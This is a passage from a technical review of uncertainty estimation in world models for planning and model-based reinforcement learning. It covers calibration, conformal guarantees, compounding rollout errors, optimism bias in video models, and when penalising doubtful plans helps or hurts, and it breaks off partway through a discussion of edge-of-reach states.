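Second, Malik and colleagues corrected each state variable separately, which doesn't calibrate the state as a whole. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) notes that two independent variables both fall inside their 90% intervals only 81% of the time. For 20 independent variables, this drops to 12%. If the 20 variables depend on one another, it can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. A designer who wants a useful step confidence should therefore check how often all the variables that matter to the plan are within tolerance at the same time.

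### When planning changes the data

Held-out transitions come from whatever policy collected the data, but a planner chooses different actions. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect of this mismatch with conformal prediction. The basic version of the method measures the model's error on held-out transitions, finds the size that 90% of the errors stay below (with a small correction for sample size), and draws a region of that size around each new prediction. The region contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time, whatever the shape of the error distribution, as long as new transitions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

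One experiment used a published world model that predicts features of camera images, and 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm. The model made larger errors on larger movements. The calibration samples were chosen to favour small movements, and the test samples to favour large ones. As this difference grew, with the same model and robot, the share of outcomes inside the regions meant to contain 90% of them fell from 90.2% to 81.6%, 69.0% and finally 55.0%.

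The remedy is to weight each held-out error by how much more common its transition is under the new policy than under the old one. A simple classifier, trained to tell old transitions from new ones, can estimate these weights without outcome data. Weighting restored coverage at the strongest shift to 90.9%, but it reduced precision, because the 500 calibration samples then carried only as much information as about 73 equally weighted ones. When the researchers capped the weights at five to reduce this loss, coverage fell to 83.8%.

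Weighting works only if the old data includes some of the transitions that the new policy makes. It always did in this experiment, because both samples came from the same 192 transitions. A planner that searches for high scores may choose transitions that the data doesn't contain, and then there are no errors to reweight. Coverage is an average over all the new transitions, so it can be correct even when the regions around the chosen plans are too small.

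### From one step to many

Step confidences that are right for real starting states can be wrong later in a rollout, because the model is then working from its own output and errors that share a cause add up. Shahid and Fleming (2025), in *HopCast*, add that the error depends on how the simulation reached a state. If the model places a robot at a door after two steps, the robot is probably there. If it does so after thirty steps, the robot may be somewhere else, but an estimator that uses only the simulated state and action assigns the same uncertainty in both cases.

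One solution is to carry the uncertainty through the simulation. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) notes that no exact formula exists for passing a distribution through nonlinear dynamics, so planners usually approximate it with many sampled rollouts. Shahid and Fleming's HopCast instead learns from the errors of past rollouts. They run their model from the start of recorded trajectories and store its error at each step, together with the starting state, the recorded state at that step and the step number. In a new rollout, a network compares the simulated state and its context with these records and retrieves the errors from similar situations. HopCast then corrects the prediction using the average of these errors and computes an interval from their spread.

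The retrieved errors already include the error accumulated since the start of the rollout, so a planner could use the share of them within tolerance directly as the carried confidence. Shahid and Fleming report that HopCast had lower calibration errors than ensembles on several simulated physical systems, and that a planner got better results on several control tasks when HopCast replaced its ensemble. The method still needs past rollouts that resemble the new one.

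Another approach trains the model to be less certain about the distant future. *Learning to Be Uncertain* (Wan, Gan and Zhan, 2026) presents HAUWM, an ensemble that learns from videos without action labels. It predicts frames at randomly chosen distances into the future, and part of its training objective encourages predicted variance to grow with that distance. After further training for control, it outperformed earlier methods on three groups of simulated tasks, two of which involve robot arms.

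Variance that grows with the horizon is more realistic than flat variance, but growth alone doesn't make it match the prediction errors. Some uncertainties shrink with time. Nobody can predict the exact path of a marble in a bowl, but it will end up at the bottom. Predicting videos without action labels also adds uncertainty about what the agent will do, which disappears once a planner has fixed the actions. When two plans are the same length, the growth they share does little to help compare them.

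Liu and colleagues remove this shared growth by keeping a running average and standard deviation of the disagreement at each step of the rollout. They flag a simulated state only if its disagreement is unusually high for that step. If too many states in a rollout are flagged, the agent does not train on it. In a driving simulator, their agent earned a reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, though its crashes were more severe. The agent also received a bonus for exploring uncertain states, so this comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. A relative threshold can also miss widespread errors, because if almost every rollout is wrong by step 15, a wrong one does not stand out.

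Conformal methods can give guarantees for whole plans. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) divides the allowed failure probability equally among the steps. If a 20-step plan may fail 10% of the time, each step may fail 0.5% of the time. The chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of the steps' separate chances, so the total stays within 10% even if the errors share a cause. A 0.5% limit requires at least 199 held-out transitions, because a smaller sample gives no finite error bound at that level. The method also fits an ellipsoid around the latent states in the calibration data and keeps plans inside it, since the error bounds may not hold elsewhere.

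A guarantee for one step doesn't automatically apply to the next. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (2024) extends its one-step guarantee by assuming that the controller corrects the gap between the planned and actual states at every step, so each later error has the same form as the first. A 20-step rollout without real observations has no such corrections.

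Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, calibrates the length of the rollout directly. The method first estimates how many steps the model can simulate before its error becomes too large, using the one-step error and the rate at which small differences grow, which are ε and L in the bound on compounding error. It then multiplies the estimate by a factor chosen from held-out data. The planner gets a limit on the horizon rather than the weight for every step that carried confidence provides.

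### Video world models

Several of these estimators rely on the spread of sampled futures, which is informative only if the model's samples vary as much as reality does. Samples from current video models often don't. *CaliBench* found significant miscalibration in 28 of the 44 combinations of model and scene that produced enough usable videos. In the most extreme case, a die landed on the same number in all 32 videos from Google's Veo 3.1. A planner that used the spread of those videos to measure uncertainty would treat the roll as certain. With only 32 videos per scene, the test detects only large errors, so the other 16 combinations may be miscalibrated too.

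Mei and colleagues' error predictor does not depend on this spread. They tested it on a real robot arm under unfamiliar conditions, changing the background, the lighting, the clutter, the target object or the look of the gripper, with ten recordings for each change. In the examples they show, the predictor gave low confidence to the parts of the video the model got wrong, such as objects that appeared from nowhere. However, its theoretical guarantee covers only situations like those in its training data. The video model takes in only a limited number of past frames, so in a long simulation the predictor can also lose track of a region it had marked as doubtful.

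## What happens when the world model is systematically wrong?

A confidence discount depends on the system's estimated uncertainty. If the world model is badly wrong but the estimated uncertainty is low, the discount barely reduces the effect of the error.

In the two-plan example, plan B depends on its third transition, and a doubt of 0.5 there was enough to make plan A win. Suppose instead that this transition is impossible, like lifting a cube that the gripper has missed, but its reported doubt is only 0.02, as it is everywhere else. B's two rewards of 4 now have carried confidences of 0.941 and 0.922, so B wins by 7.45 to 4.80, even though it earns nothing in reality.

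Changing the fallback value or the map from doubt to confidence doesn't solve this. Both plans now have the same doubt at every step, so they lose the same amount of confidence, and a constant fallback value changes both scores equally. A steeper map lowers both scores, and A overtakes B only if the map turns a doubt of 0.02 into a confidence of about 0.76 or less. At 0.76 per step, A's five rewards add up to 3.11 and B's two to 3.09, but the planner then ranks almost any early reward above a later one.

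The discount can turn a good choice into a bad one. Suppose a third plan, C, yields 3 at each of steps 2, 3 and 4, and its second transition has a doubt of 0.3. Suppose also that the doubts for A and C are accurate, and that a plan earns nothing more after a failed prediction.

| Plan | Simulated total | Discounted score | Average real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| B | 8 | 7.45 | 0 |
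| C | 9 | 6.05 | 6.05 |

The discount makes the planner switch from C, the best plan, to B, because it cuts C's total by a third and B's by only 7%. The discount penalizes plans with accurate uncertainty estimates more than plans whose predictions are wrong but whose estimated uncertainty is low.

A larger search makes this more likely. Suppose an estimator assigns high uncertainty to 95% of impossible transitions and misses the rest. If a planner compares ten plans like B, each with a different impossible transition, the estimator has a 40% chance of missing at least one. With 50 such plans, the chance is 92%. These figures assume that the misses are independent, so the real chances are probably lower.

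*Search or Scoring?* (2026) examines planners that use predicted camera images. In one environment, the planner's cost function separated successes from failures well when applied to the actual resulting image (AUROC 0.94), but barely better than chance when applied to the predicted image (0.54). Once the model's errors grew, the search selected the actions that the model overrated most, and a larger search exploited these errors more. A confidence discount can counter this only for errors that the uncertainty estimate detects.

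### Errors that all the models share

An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members make. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with models too simple for their task. They first trained neural networks of three sizes on 5,000 points from the curve y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x). The largest networks fitted it well. The smaller ones got parts of it wrong, and neither ensemble disagreement nor three related measures of epistemic uncertainty reliably showed where.

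A learned variance did. A network with this feature outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input, and training minimizes

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ².

A larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second. If the network misses by about 0.5 throughout some region and is too simple to do better, the total is lowest at σ² = 0.25. The learned variance therefore matches the squared error that training cannot remove.

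Abbas and colleagues then tested both measures on Acrobot, the arm-swinging task, with world models that had as few as four hidden units. Like STEVE, their agent averaged critic targets with different numbers of simulated steps. A target with h steps had a weight proportional to

exp(−(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_h)/τ),

where uₖ is the uncertainty of step k and τ is a constant. This is the product of a confidence exp(−u/τ) for each step, so the weights are carried confidences rescaled to add up to 1.

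Without these weights, planning with the smallest models ruined learning. With the learned variance as u, the agent learned faster than one without a model and eventually matched its performance. With ensemble variance, the agent did equally well early on, but its performance consistently collapsed later. The researchers think the ensemble's models had converged on similar wrong predictions. STEVE can fail in the same way because it doesn't account for bias that all its models share.

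Acrobot is deterministic, but in a stochastic environment learned variance would respond to ordinary randomness as well as model error. It also needs real data that shows the error, whereas ensembles can often detect a lack of data. On Acrobot, a measure that combined the two correlated more strongly with the true error than either alone, throughout training.

### Simulations that return to familiar states

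The model in the Acrobot experiment was too small, but Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found confident errors in the recurrent world models that Dreamer agents use, on tasks the agents had learned. They trained agents on four control tasks, with five runs each, and used the world models to simulate 50 steps at a time. To measure the error, they trained a decoder to read body positions from the latent state. They then executed the same actions in the real environment (itself a physics simulator) and compared the positions.

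When a rollout began in a familiar state, the error grew while the disagreement among five models stayed low. When it began in an unfamiliar state, the disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the same low level, even though the error kept growing.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which simulated states move toward regions where the model has plenty of training data, whether or not the real environment would. By contrast, on a similar robot, the predictions of an ensemble that predicted joint positions and speeds directly became unstable, and its disagreement rose along with its error. The researchers base the attractor explanation on two-dimensional maps of a few rollouts and present it as an observation, not a firm finding.

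The simulations also overestimated rewards. A trained agent spends much of its time in states where it does well, so a rollout that drifts toward familiar states may also drift toward rewarding ones. When the model received a real observation before each prediction, its reward estimates were accurate.

Carrying confidence forward solves part of this problem, because once early doubt lowers the confidence, low doubt later in the rollout cannot raise it again. But if the rollout begins in a familiar state and the doubt is 0.02 at every step, the carried confidence after ten steps is 0.82, however far the simulation has drifted from reality. Any other ten-step plan with low doubt gets nearly the same confidence, so the planner cannot use it to identify which simulation has drifted.

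Video models can show a similar pattern. *PlayWorld* (2026) tested robot policies inside several of them. When a policy produced interactions that were rare in the training data, the weaker models either moved back toward familiar outcomes or generated unrealistic motion. Unrealistic motion may be easier to detect because it looks wrong.

### Information that disappears from the simulation

A simulation can also lose a fact that the agent has just observed, as happened with the obstacles in the driving experiment by Kwon and colleagues. The classifier's AUROC dropped most at the first simulated step, from 0.85 to 0.79.

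This loss matters because a planner scores actions using simulated states. If the obstacle has disappeared from those states, driving straight ahead looks as safe as it would on an empty road. Disagreement among five prediction networks gave no warning, since it detected obstacles at close to chance (0.52 after one step, 0.51 after fifteen). Kwon and colleagues conclude that the networks all dropped the obstacles from their predictions in the same way.

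When the system received the obstacles' coordinates from the driving simulator, it avoided all 28 in its test drives. Without the coordinates, it avoided none of the nine obstacles on one route. But the second test also removed several steering aids, so it does not show how much of the failure came from the world model. The study covers only one trained model. Its classifier learned from states that included real observations, which may exaggerate the decline on simulated states.

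An uncertainty estimate that scores 0.52 as an obstacle detector isn't necessarily bad, because a model can be both certain and correct about an obstacle. But in this study, the simulations with obstacles were losing important information, so a useful estimate should have been higher for them. The planner gave disagreement a small bonus to encourage exploration. Penalizing disagreement instead wouldn't have helped, because it was almost the same with and without obstacles.

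Other information never reaches the model. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) examines why model uncertainty can be a poor guide to risk. It attributes the mismatch in its experiments to a damping coefficient the agent couldn't observe, combined with dynamics that changed past a certain angle. As with the navigation app that lacks bridge heights, more data of the same kind may only reduce the model's uncertainty about its average prediction.

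### A bias toward success in video models

World models for robots often learn from demonstrations, most of which succeed. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can produce wrong predictions. A model learns both what usually happens next in a scene and how the robot's actions change it. If nearly every gripper that approaches a cube in the training data picks it up, the model can rely too heavily on that usual outcome and predict a successful grasp even when the given actions would miss. The paper calls this optimism bias and defines it as the share of failing action sequences for which the model predicts success. The bias was pervasive across 12 model configurations, and models that generated realistic-looking video could still have it.

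*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models' predictions with real recordings of robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each recording lasted about two minutes and contained several attempts, about 40% of which failed. Given the first image and the recorded actions, each model had to predict the rest of the video. In one example, the real gripper missed the fruit, but the predicted video showed the robot holding it.

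The best model on the main robot scored 73 out of 100 for keeping the arm and objects in the right places over full recordings, but 60 for getting the physical outcomes right. The other four models tested on that robot scored between 33 and 42 for outcomes. All the models placed the arm or hand more accurately than the objects it handled. Cosmos 3, for instance, scored 89 for the position of the arm and 45 for the objects. A planner that checks only whether the simulated arm moves as commanded would miss most of these errors.

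The outcome score counts every kind of mistake, including failures predicted where the robot succeeded, so it does not measure the bias itself. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this bias. They altered successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper let go too early, and executed the altered actions to find out which ones failed. On one group of simulated tasks, a published world model gave 79% of 484 failing sequences a success value above 0.5. Its average value was 0.601 for failing sequences and 0.603 for successful ones, so it hardly distinguished them.

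These three studies show that the predictions are wrong, but they did not test whether an uncertainty estimate would have flagged the errors. Yang and colleagues' explanation suggests that many estimates would not. If the prediction depends only on the scene, several models trained on the same demonstrations will probably all predict success. A measure of how often the agent has taken this particular action in this situation is more likely to detect the problem.

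### Would a better estimate of doubt be enough?

Wen and colleagues designed LucidWM's doubt to provide such a measure. It depends on the evidence behind a transition, so it can be high even when the prediction is sharp. It rose in both altered parts of their maze. In another test, they simulated 48 rollouts of 40 random actions each. The simulated states moved well outside the agent's experience, and within ten steps the median doubt passed the 95th percentile for familiar states. The same measure did not rise in the unmodified world model.

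Berger and colleagues doubt that better uncertainty estimates alone can solve the problem. They suspect it comes from the way these models learn compressed states, and they suggest changing how the model represents states and simulates transitions between them. This is a hypothesis, and they did not test LucidWM or any other evidence-based measure.

The two groups also tested different conditions. Wen and colleagues' maze tests used real camera images of changed places, and the random actions took the simulation away from familiar states. Berger and colleagues' rollouts followed a trained policy and stayed in or returned to familiar states while diverging from reality. If uncertainty is based on how much experience the agent has, it should be low in those states. Such an estimate can help only if it rises at the step where the simulation goes wrong.

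The model's uncertainty may rise at an abrupt error, such as a cube that jumps to the robot's arm after a missed grasp, because the agent has probably never experienced that combination of state and action. Gradual drift is harder to catch, because each simulated step may resemble many real ones even though the whole trajectory is wrong.

Wen and colleagues' ranking test comes closest to Berger and colleagues' question, because it compared simulated steps with real outcomes. Dropping the fifth of simulated steps with the lowest carried confidence at each depth reduced the error on all three robot tasks by up to 23%, but most of the error remained. Carried confidence therefore contains some information about drift. Wen and colleagues' theoretical bound has a related limit, because it tightens only where doubt comes before the error.

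A fairer comparison would run LucidWM from familiar states under a trained policy and check its uncertainty against the robot's real body positions. Until someone does this, low uncertainty late in a long rollout is weak evidence that the simulation is still correct.

### Learning doubt from failed predictions

An agent can also find errors its model makes confidently by comparing its predictions with what happens. The planner in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty* (Kohankhaki, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2023) does this. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible action sequences and spends most of its simulations on the promising branches. In this study, the agent plans with a game's original rules but plays under slightly different ones.

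After each real action, the agent records the squared difference between the predicted and actual next states:

U(s, a) = (predicted next state − actual next state)².

Every 5,000 steps, a neural network trains on these records to predict U for any state and action. The search uses the predicted error in four places.

1. **Choosing a branch.** Ordinary search adds an exploration bonus to each branch's average reward. The new method multiplies the bonus by 1 − α, where α is larger for branches with a higher predicted error.
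2. **Adding branches.** The method often deletes one of the new branches. Those with a higher predicted error are more likely to go.
3. **Simulating.** From a new state, the search simulates several rollouts and averages their returns, with weights proportional to exp(−σ/τ). Here σ is the discounted sum of predicted errors along the rollout, and τ sets how little the errors matter.
4. **Updating the tree.** Before adding a return to a branch's total, the method multiplies it by a weight that is smaller if the branch has a higher predicted error than its alternatives.

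The weights in the third stage work much like carried confidence, because exp(−σ/τ) is a product with one factor for each step. With τ = 0.1, a rollout with a total predicted error of 0.2 gets 14% of the weight of a rollout with none. However, the weights add up to 1, so if all the rollouts from a state are equally doubtful, weighting doesn't change their average return. τ starts at 10, where the predicted errors have little influence, and falls to 0.1 as the agent collects data.

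Kohankhaki and colleagues tested two versions of the method on three simple video games. One version was given the exact size of every prediction error, but not the true rules. The other had to learn the errors by playing. The team compared both versions with ordinary searches that used either the true rules or the wrong ones.

| Game | How the real rules differ | With exact errors | With learned errors |
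|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Shooting fails in 5 of 10 positions | Better than the true rules | Better than the true rules |
| Freeway | Doing nothing moves the player up in 6 of 10 positions | Better than the wrong rules | Better than the wrong rules, but well below the true ones |
| Breakout | The paddle fails to stop the ball in 2 of 10 positions | Almost as good as the true rules | Better than the wrong rules, but worse than with exact errors |

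The Space Invaders result overstates the method's benefit. An ordinary search scored 18.4 points on average with the true rules and 16.3 with the wrong ones, while the new method, given the model's exact errors, scored 23.8 out of a possible 24. The model was wrong in the same positions where the player couldn't shoot, so avoiding doubtful transitions happened to be a good strategy. The Freeway and Breakout results are more representative, and in those games the accuracy of the learned error estimates seems to have limited performance.

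Learning the size of an error can be easier than learning the correct prediction. A state in Space Invaders is 306 numbers, while the error in predicting it is a single number. In a small grid with a wall missing from the model, an agent with a very simple error predictor found the goal almost as efficiently as one with the true map. An agent that tried to relearn the transitions with an equally simple network never found the goal. Relearning them with a larger network of 16 hidden units still worked less well than using the error predictor.

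With this kind of doubt, the agent can eventually reject plan B, but only after trying it. Suppose the agent starts with a doubt of 0.02 for the third transition and gives this starting value as much weight as ten real tries. Each failure raises the doubt, and plan A overtakes B when the doubt passes about 0.37, which takes six failures. If the starting value counts as only one try, a single failure is enough, but the agent will then also give up on a good action after one unlucky failure.

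Learning from failures is unsuitable when even one failure would be unacceptable. The method also relies on the network to generalize from past errors to situations the agent has not tried. All three games were deterministic, and in a random environment the squared difference would include variation due to chance. The squared difference also counts errors that don't affect the return, such as mispredicting the background.

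### Replanning and collecting new data

Frequent replanning limits how long a confident error can mislead the agent. In Berger and colleagues' experiments, predictions that began in unfamiliar states became more accurate as real observations arrived.

Replanning updates the agent's estimate of the current state but doesn't correct its world model. If a robot fails to grasp a cube, it detects that the cube is still on the table, but its model predicts again that the same grasp will succeed, so it repeats the attempt. To avoid this loop, the planner has to record that the prediction failed.

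*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) tests a simple form of memory for world models written as computer code. When a prediction proves wrong, the planner marks the position and cuts short any later simulation that crosses it. In two one-dimensional tasks, a single contact with the unmodelled region was enough in all eleven settings. When the model was right, the method behaved exactly like ordinary replanning. It worked less well in a two-dimensional task, where it failed in 7 of 20 episodes at the most distant setting.

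The more lasting remedy is to train the world model on the cases it got wrong. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) proposes a method, CURE, for deciding where to collect this data. CURE compares the planner with simple alternatives that always take the same action. It takes the planner's predicted improvement over each alternative and subtracts an allowance for the model's error on validation data and for how far the planner strays from the training data. If the result is too low for any alternative, CURE collects new video clips where the test failed and checks again, until it has used up its data budget. Validation error can reveal a confident mistake that the model's reported uncertainty would miss, provided the validation data includes it.

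For robots, the new data has to include failures. *VLAW* (2026) found that video models fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations were too optimistic, and that training on real successes and failures largely removed this bias. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the effect on predicted success rates, using 240 action sequences from four robot policies. The baseline model's predictions were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, and it most clearly overestimated policies that rarely succeeded. Further training with counterfactual examples, which show what other actions would have led to, reduced the average error to 7.1 points.

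The kind of failure also matters. Xu and colleagues compared fresh failures, produced by running a robot policy, with constructed failures, made by altering successful demonstrations partway through. The constructed ones show how a different action changes the outcome in the same situation. The table gives the results on the 484 failing sequences and their successful counterparts.

| Failures added to the training data | Failing sequences with a value above 0.5 | Average value, failing | Average value, successful |
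|---|---|---|---|
| None (published model) | 79% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 140 fresh failures | 67% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 140 constructed failures | 47% | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 242 constructed failures, longer training | 30% | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The fresh failures lowered the values of successful and failing sequences almost equally, so the gap between them changed little. The constructed failures widened that gap much more, and a planner needs it to tell good sequences from bad ones. The two sets of failures also differed in other ways, such as type and timing, so the shared starting situations may not be the only reason for the better result.

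Training on constructed failures only partly fixed the problem. The model in the last row rated 38% of successful sequences as failures, compared with 31% for a model with the same amount of extra training but no constructed failures. It still could not separate success from failure on a group of longer tasks. With a real robot arm and a cup, the number of failing sequences whose predicted video looked more like a success fell from 27 to 10 out of 30, but the improvement did not clearly transfer to a cube.

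Better predictions did not make the robots more successful. On the simulated tasks, the average success rate was 96.6% with the constructed failures and 96.8% without them. On two kitchen tasks, one version of the training made the model more sensitive to changes in the actions, but successful drawer openings fell from 28 of 30 to 17 of 30. The same network also chooses the robot's actions, so learning to imitate failed actions may have contributed to the drop. When Xu and colleagues stopped the network from learning actions from the failures, drawer openings rose to 20 of 30, and success at closing a double door rose from 23 of 30 to 30 of 30.

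## When does discounting doubtful plans do more harm than good?

Discounting may be the wrong response even when an agent's doubt is accurate. The agent may gain more by testing a doubtful step than by avoiding it, or it may need to plan through many slightly doubtful steps to reach a distant reward. Some experiments suggest that penalties for doubt have worked for a different reason than their designers thought.

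### Lost learning

An agent that avoids every doubtful state never collects the data that would remove the doubt. If we ignore the small doubts of 0.02 in the earlier example, plan A earns 5, while plan B has a 50% chance of earning 8 and otherwise earns nothing. If B's third transition either always works or never does, one attempt shows which.

After the discount, A scores 5 and B scores 4, so the agent chooses A every time and never learns whether B works. It could instead try B once and then keep the better plan. Over n episodes, always choosing A earns 5n. Trying B first earns 8n if B works. If B fails, the agent earns nothing in the first episode and 5(n − 1) over the rest. On average, trying B first earns 6.5n − 2.5.

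| Episodes | Always A | Try B and learn from the result | Try B, but unable to learn or recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 62.5 | 40 |

The last column applies to a robot that breaks if B fails, and also to an agent with a fixed policy that repeats B whatever happens. In both cases the discount correctly favors A. It wrongly favors A when a failure uses up one episode and the agent has at least one more in which to use what it learned. If a failure also requires repairs costing D, trying B is still worthwhile if D is below 3n − 5, which is 25 for ten episodes. Uncertainty should therefore raise a plan's score when the agent can recover from a mistake and learn from it, and lower the score when it can't.

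An agent can do both at different times. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, use one uncertainty estimate with opposite signs in simulation and reality. The policy proposes four or five actions, and the planner simulates a few steps after each one and scores it by

total simulated reward + α × total ensemble disagreement.

α is negative when the agent chooses actions for the simulated rollouts that train its policy, and positive when it acts in the real environment. In one version the values are −2 and 1. An action with a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 1 then scores 8 in simulation and 11 in reality, while an action with a reward of 9 and a disagreement of 3 scores 3 and 12. The agent trains on the first action and tries the second in reality, where the result improves its model. MEEE also combines caution and curiosity in this way, but it looks only one step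 ahead.

Adding COPlanner to MBPO raised final performance by 17% on one set of simulated robots and by 33% on another. Adding it to DreamerV3 more than halved the data needed on tasks with camera images and raised performance by about 10%. Wang and colleagues also tested COPlanner's two halves, curiosity and caution, separately on four tasks. Curiosity alone helped considerably on all of them, and caution alone helped less. On a task with rare rewards, one of the eight training runs that used caution alone never produced a useful policy. These results support the objection, but the "real" environment in these tests was a physics simulator, where a robot can fall over without causing damage.

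In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and adapted it to 10 new ones with 50 trajectories per task. To collect these trajectories, their agent ignored the task reward, simulated several candidate plans and carried out the one with the largest expected model error. It estimated the error by turning a predicted latent state into an image and back, then measuring how much the state had changed. The new data raised the planner's average score on the new tasks from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale from 0 to 1. Data from expert policies or human players raised it to 0.362, while data from random actions lowered it to 0.228. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, but the comparison suggests that where the agent explores matters as well as how much.

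An agent may also need to seek out uncertainty within a single task. Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, study a robot that has to find a goal such as a fridge, which may be out of sight at the start. For each action sequence, their planner samples ten futures and chooses the sequence with the lowest value of

distance from the goal − β × variance of the sampled futures.

The variance is high where the robot would see part of the kitchen for the first time. The table compares the planner with and without this bonus in a simulated kitchen.

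| Share of the goal visible at the start | Successes without the bonus | Successes with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 50% to 80% | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 80% to 95% | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| At least 95% | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

The bonus helped most when the goal was hidden, and it may have done slight harm when the robot could already see it. The numbers are small, so the differences in the lower rows could be due to chance.

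Even a model trained on many kitchens can't predict where this one has its fridge until the robot looks, so the uncertainty here doesn't come from a lack of training data. A planner that discounted this variance would favour movements that keep the robot facing what it has already seen. A bonus for variance has the opposite weakness, because it also rewards the robot for watching something that stays unpredictable, like a traffic light.

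### Lost foresight

A running product can shrink so quickly that distant rewards hardly count. In the calm Crafter scenes that Wen and colleagues tested, carried confidence fell by about 13% per step. At that rate, a reward of 100 that is 50 steps away counts for less than 0.1, so a reward of 1 on the next step outweighs it.

Discounting does the most harm when the only reward comes at the end. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trains robot policies in a world model and rewards them only if they succeed. Longer simulated rollouts led to better policies throughout the tested range. The paper suggests that longer rollouts reach success more often, which gives the policy and critic more rewards to learn from.

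Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly against pessimism in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their method, NEUBAY, trains an offline agent on rollouts that often last 64 to 512 steps, without lowering the reward of doubtful ones. It takes a Bayesian approach, treating the real environment as one of many that could have produced the data, and represents these possibilities with an ensemble of 100 models. Each rollout uses one model from start to finish, and the agent learns to maximise its average return across the ensemble. The agent's policy has memory, so it can learn to work out which environment it is in and adjust its behaviour.

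They illustrate this with two slot machines. The recorded data covers only the first machine, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's disagreement about the second machine is about ten times larger, so an agent with a strong enough penalty for uncertainty always plays the first one. The Bayesian agent briefly tries the second and then settles on the better machine. Suppose it has 100 plays and spends 10 of them on the test. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the agent wins about 90 times instead of 50. If the second machine pays out 10% of the time, the agent wins about 46 times, only four fewer than if it had always played the first.

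Long rollouts also reduce an agent's dependence on its critic. Let ε be the critic's error at the end of a rollout of H steps, and let δⱼ be the error that remains after the j-th update along the rollout. The error at the start is then at most

Σ γʲδⱼ + γᴴε.

With γ = 0.99, 95% of the critic's error remains after 5 steps, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. The bound compares the critic with the correct value in the simulated world, so it doesn't include the additional error from the world model itself. Long rollouts therefore help only if the model stays accurate enough.

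NEUBAY measures uncertainty by the ensemble's disagreement and stops a rollout when this exceeds its highest value on the recorded data. On 12 data sets from simulated robots, the average score fell from 80.1 with this limit to 45.1 with a stricter limit at the 99th percentile and 22.5 at the 90th. In the failed runs, the critic severely overestimated the returns. An agent that stops simulating at a doubtful step and uses the critic instead may therefore replace a fairly good estimate with a much worse one.

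A penalty on doubtful steps did less damage. Two mild penalties left the average almost unchanged, at 79.8 and 80.4, while two stronger ones lowered it to 73.1 and 57.4. The effect varied widely between data sets. The best penalty raised the score on a hopping-robot data set from 54 to 106. But on tasks where a four-legged robot navigates a maze, even the mildest penalty lowered the average from 43 to 5.

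NEUBAY did not beat the best pessimistic methods overall. On the same 12 data sets, the strongest of them averaged 83.6, and on the maze tasks the best pessimistic model-based method scored 64.9 to NEUBAY's 28.8. NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 data sets, but only three of those leads were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality data sets, 5 of 7 medium-quality data sets that covered a moderate range of situations, and 3 of 15 medium-quality data sets that covered a narrow range. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back penalties where safety is critical, because a Bayesian agent learns partly by trying things out after deployment.

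Pessimism can also work with long rollouts. ADM-v2, a 2026 method by Ni and colleagues, simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and penalizes uncertainty. Its longest rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong. A confidence discount can also let a planner look far ahead, if confidence is very close to 1 for steps that experience supports well. The 13% loss per step in Crafter happened in ordinary scenes, so it reflects the size of LucidWM's uncertainty estimates more than the effect of multiplying confidences together.

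*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) avoids the long product of step confidences by predicting distant states directly instead of one step at a time. Its method did better than competing ones on a benchmark of 100 tasks, especially when the data was poor or the task required long-term planning. The planner still needs an estimate of how reliable each direct prediction is.

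### A different reason why penalties work

Uncertainty penalties are usually said to stop an agent from exploiting errors in its world model. If so, an agent with a perfect model shouldn't need them. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the method unchanged, including its short rollouts. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties dropped to zero and all the methods that use them became the same algorithm.

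The table compares MOBILE, a leading method that penalizes uncertainty, with RAVL, the researchers' own method. Each figure is the average over three data sets, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 76 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 98 | 8 | 97 |

A perfect model made MOBILE much worse on two of the three robots. Sims and colleagues trace the failure to states at the ends of the rollouts:

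1. Every rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts k steps.
2. Some states are so far from the recorded ones that no policy can reach them in fewer than k steps. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states.
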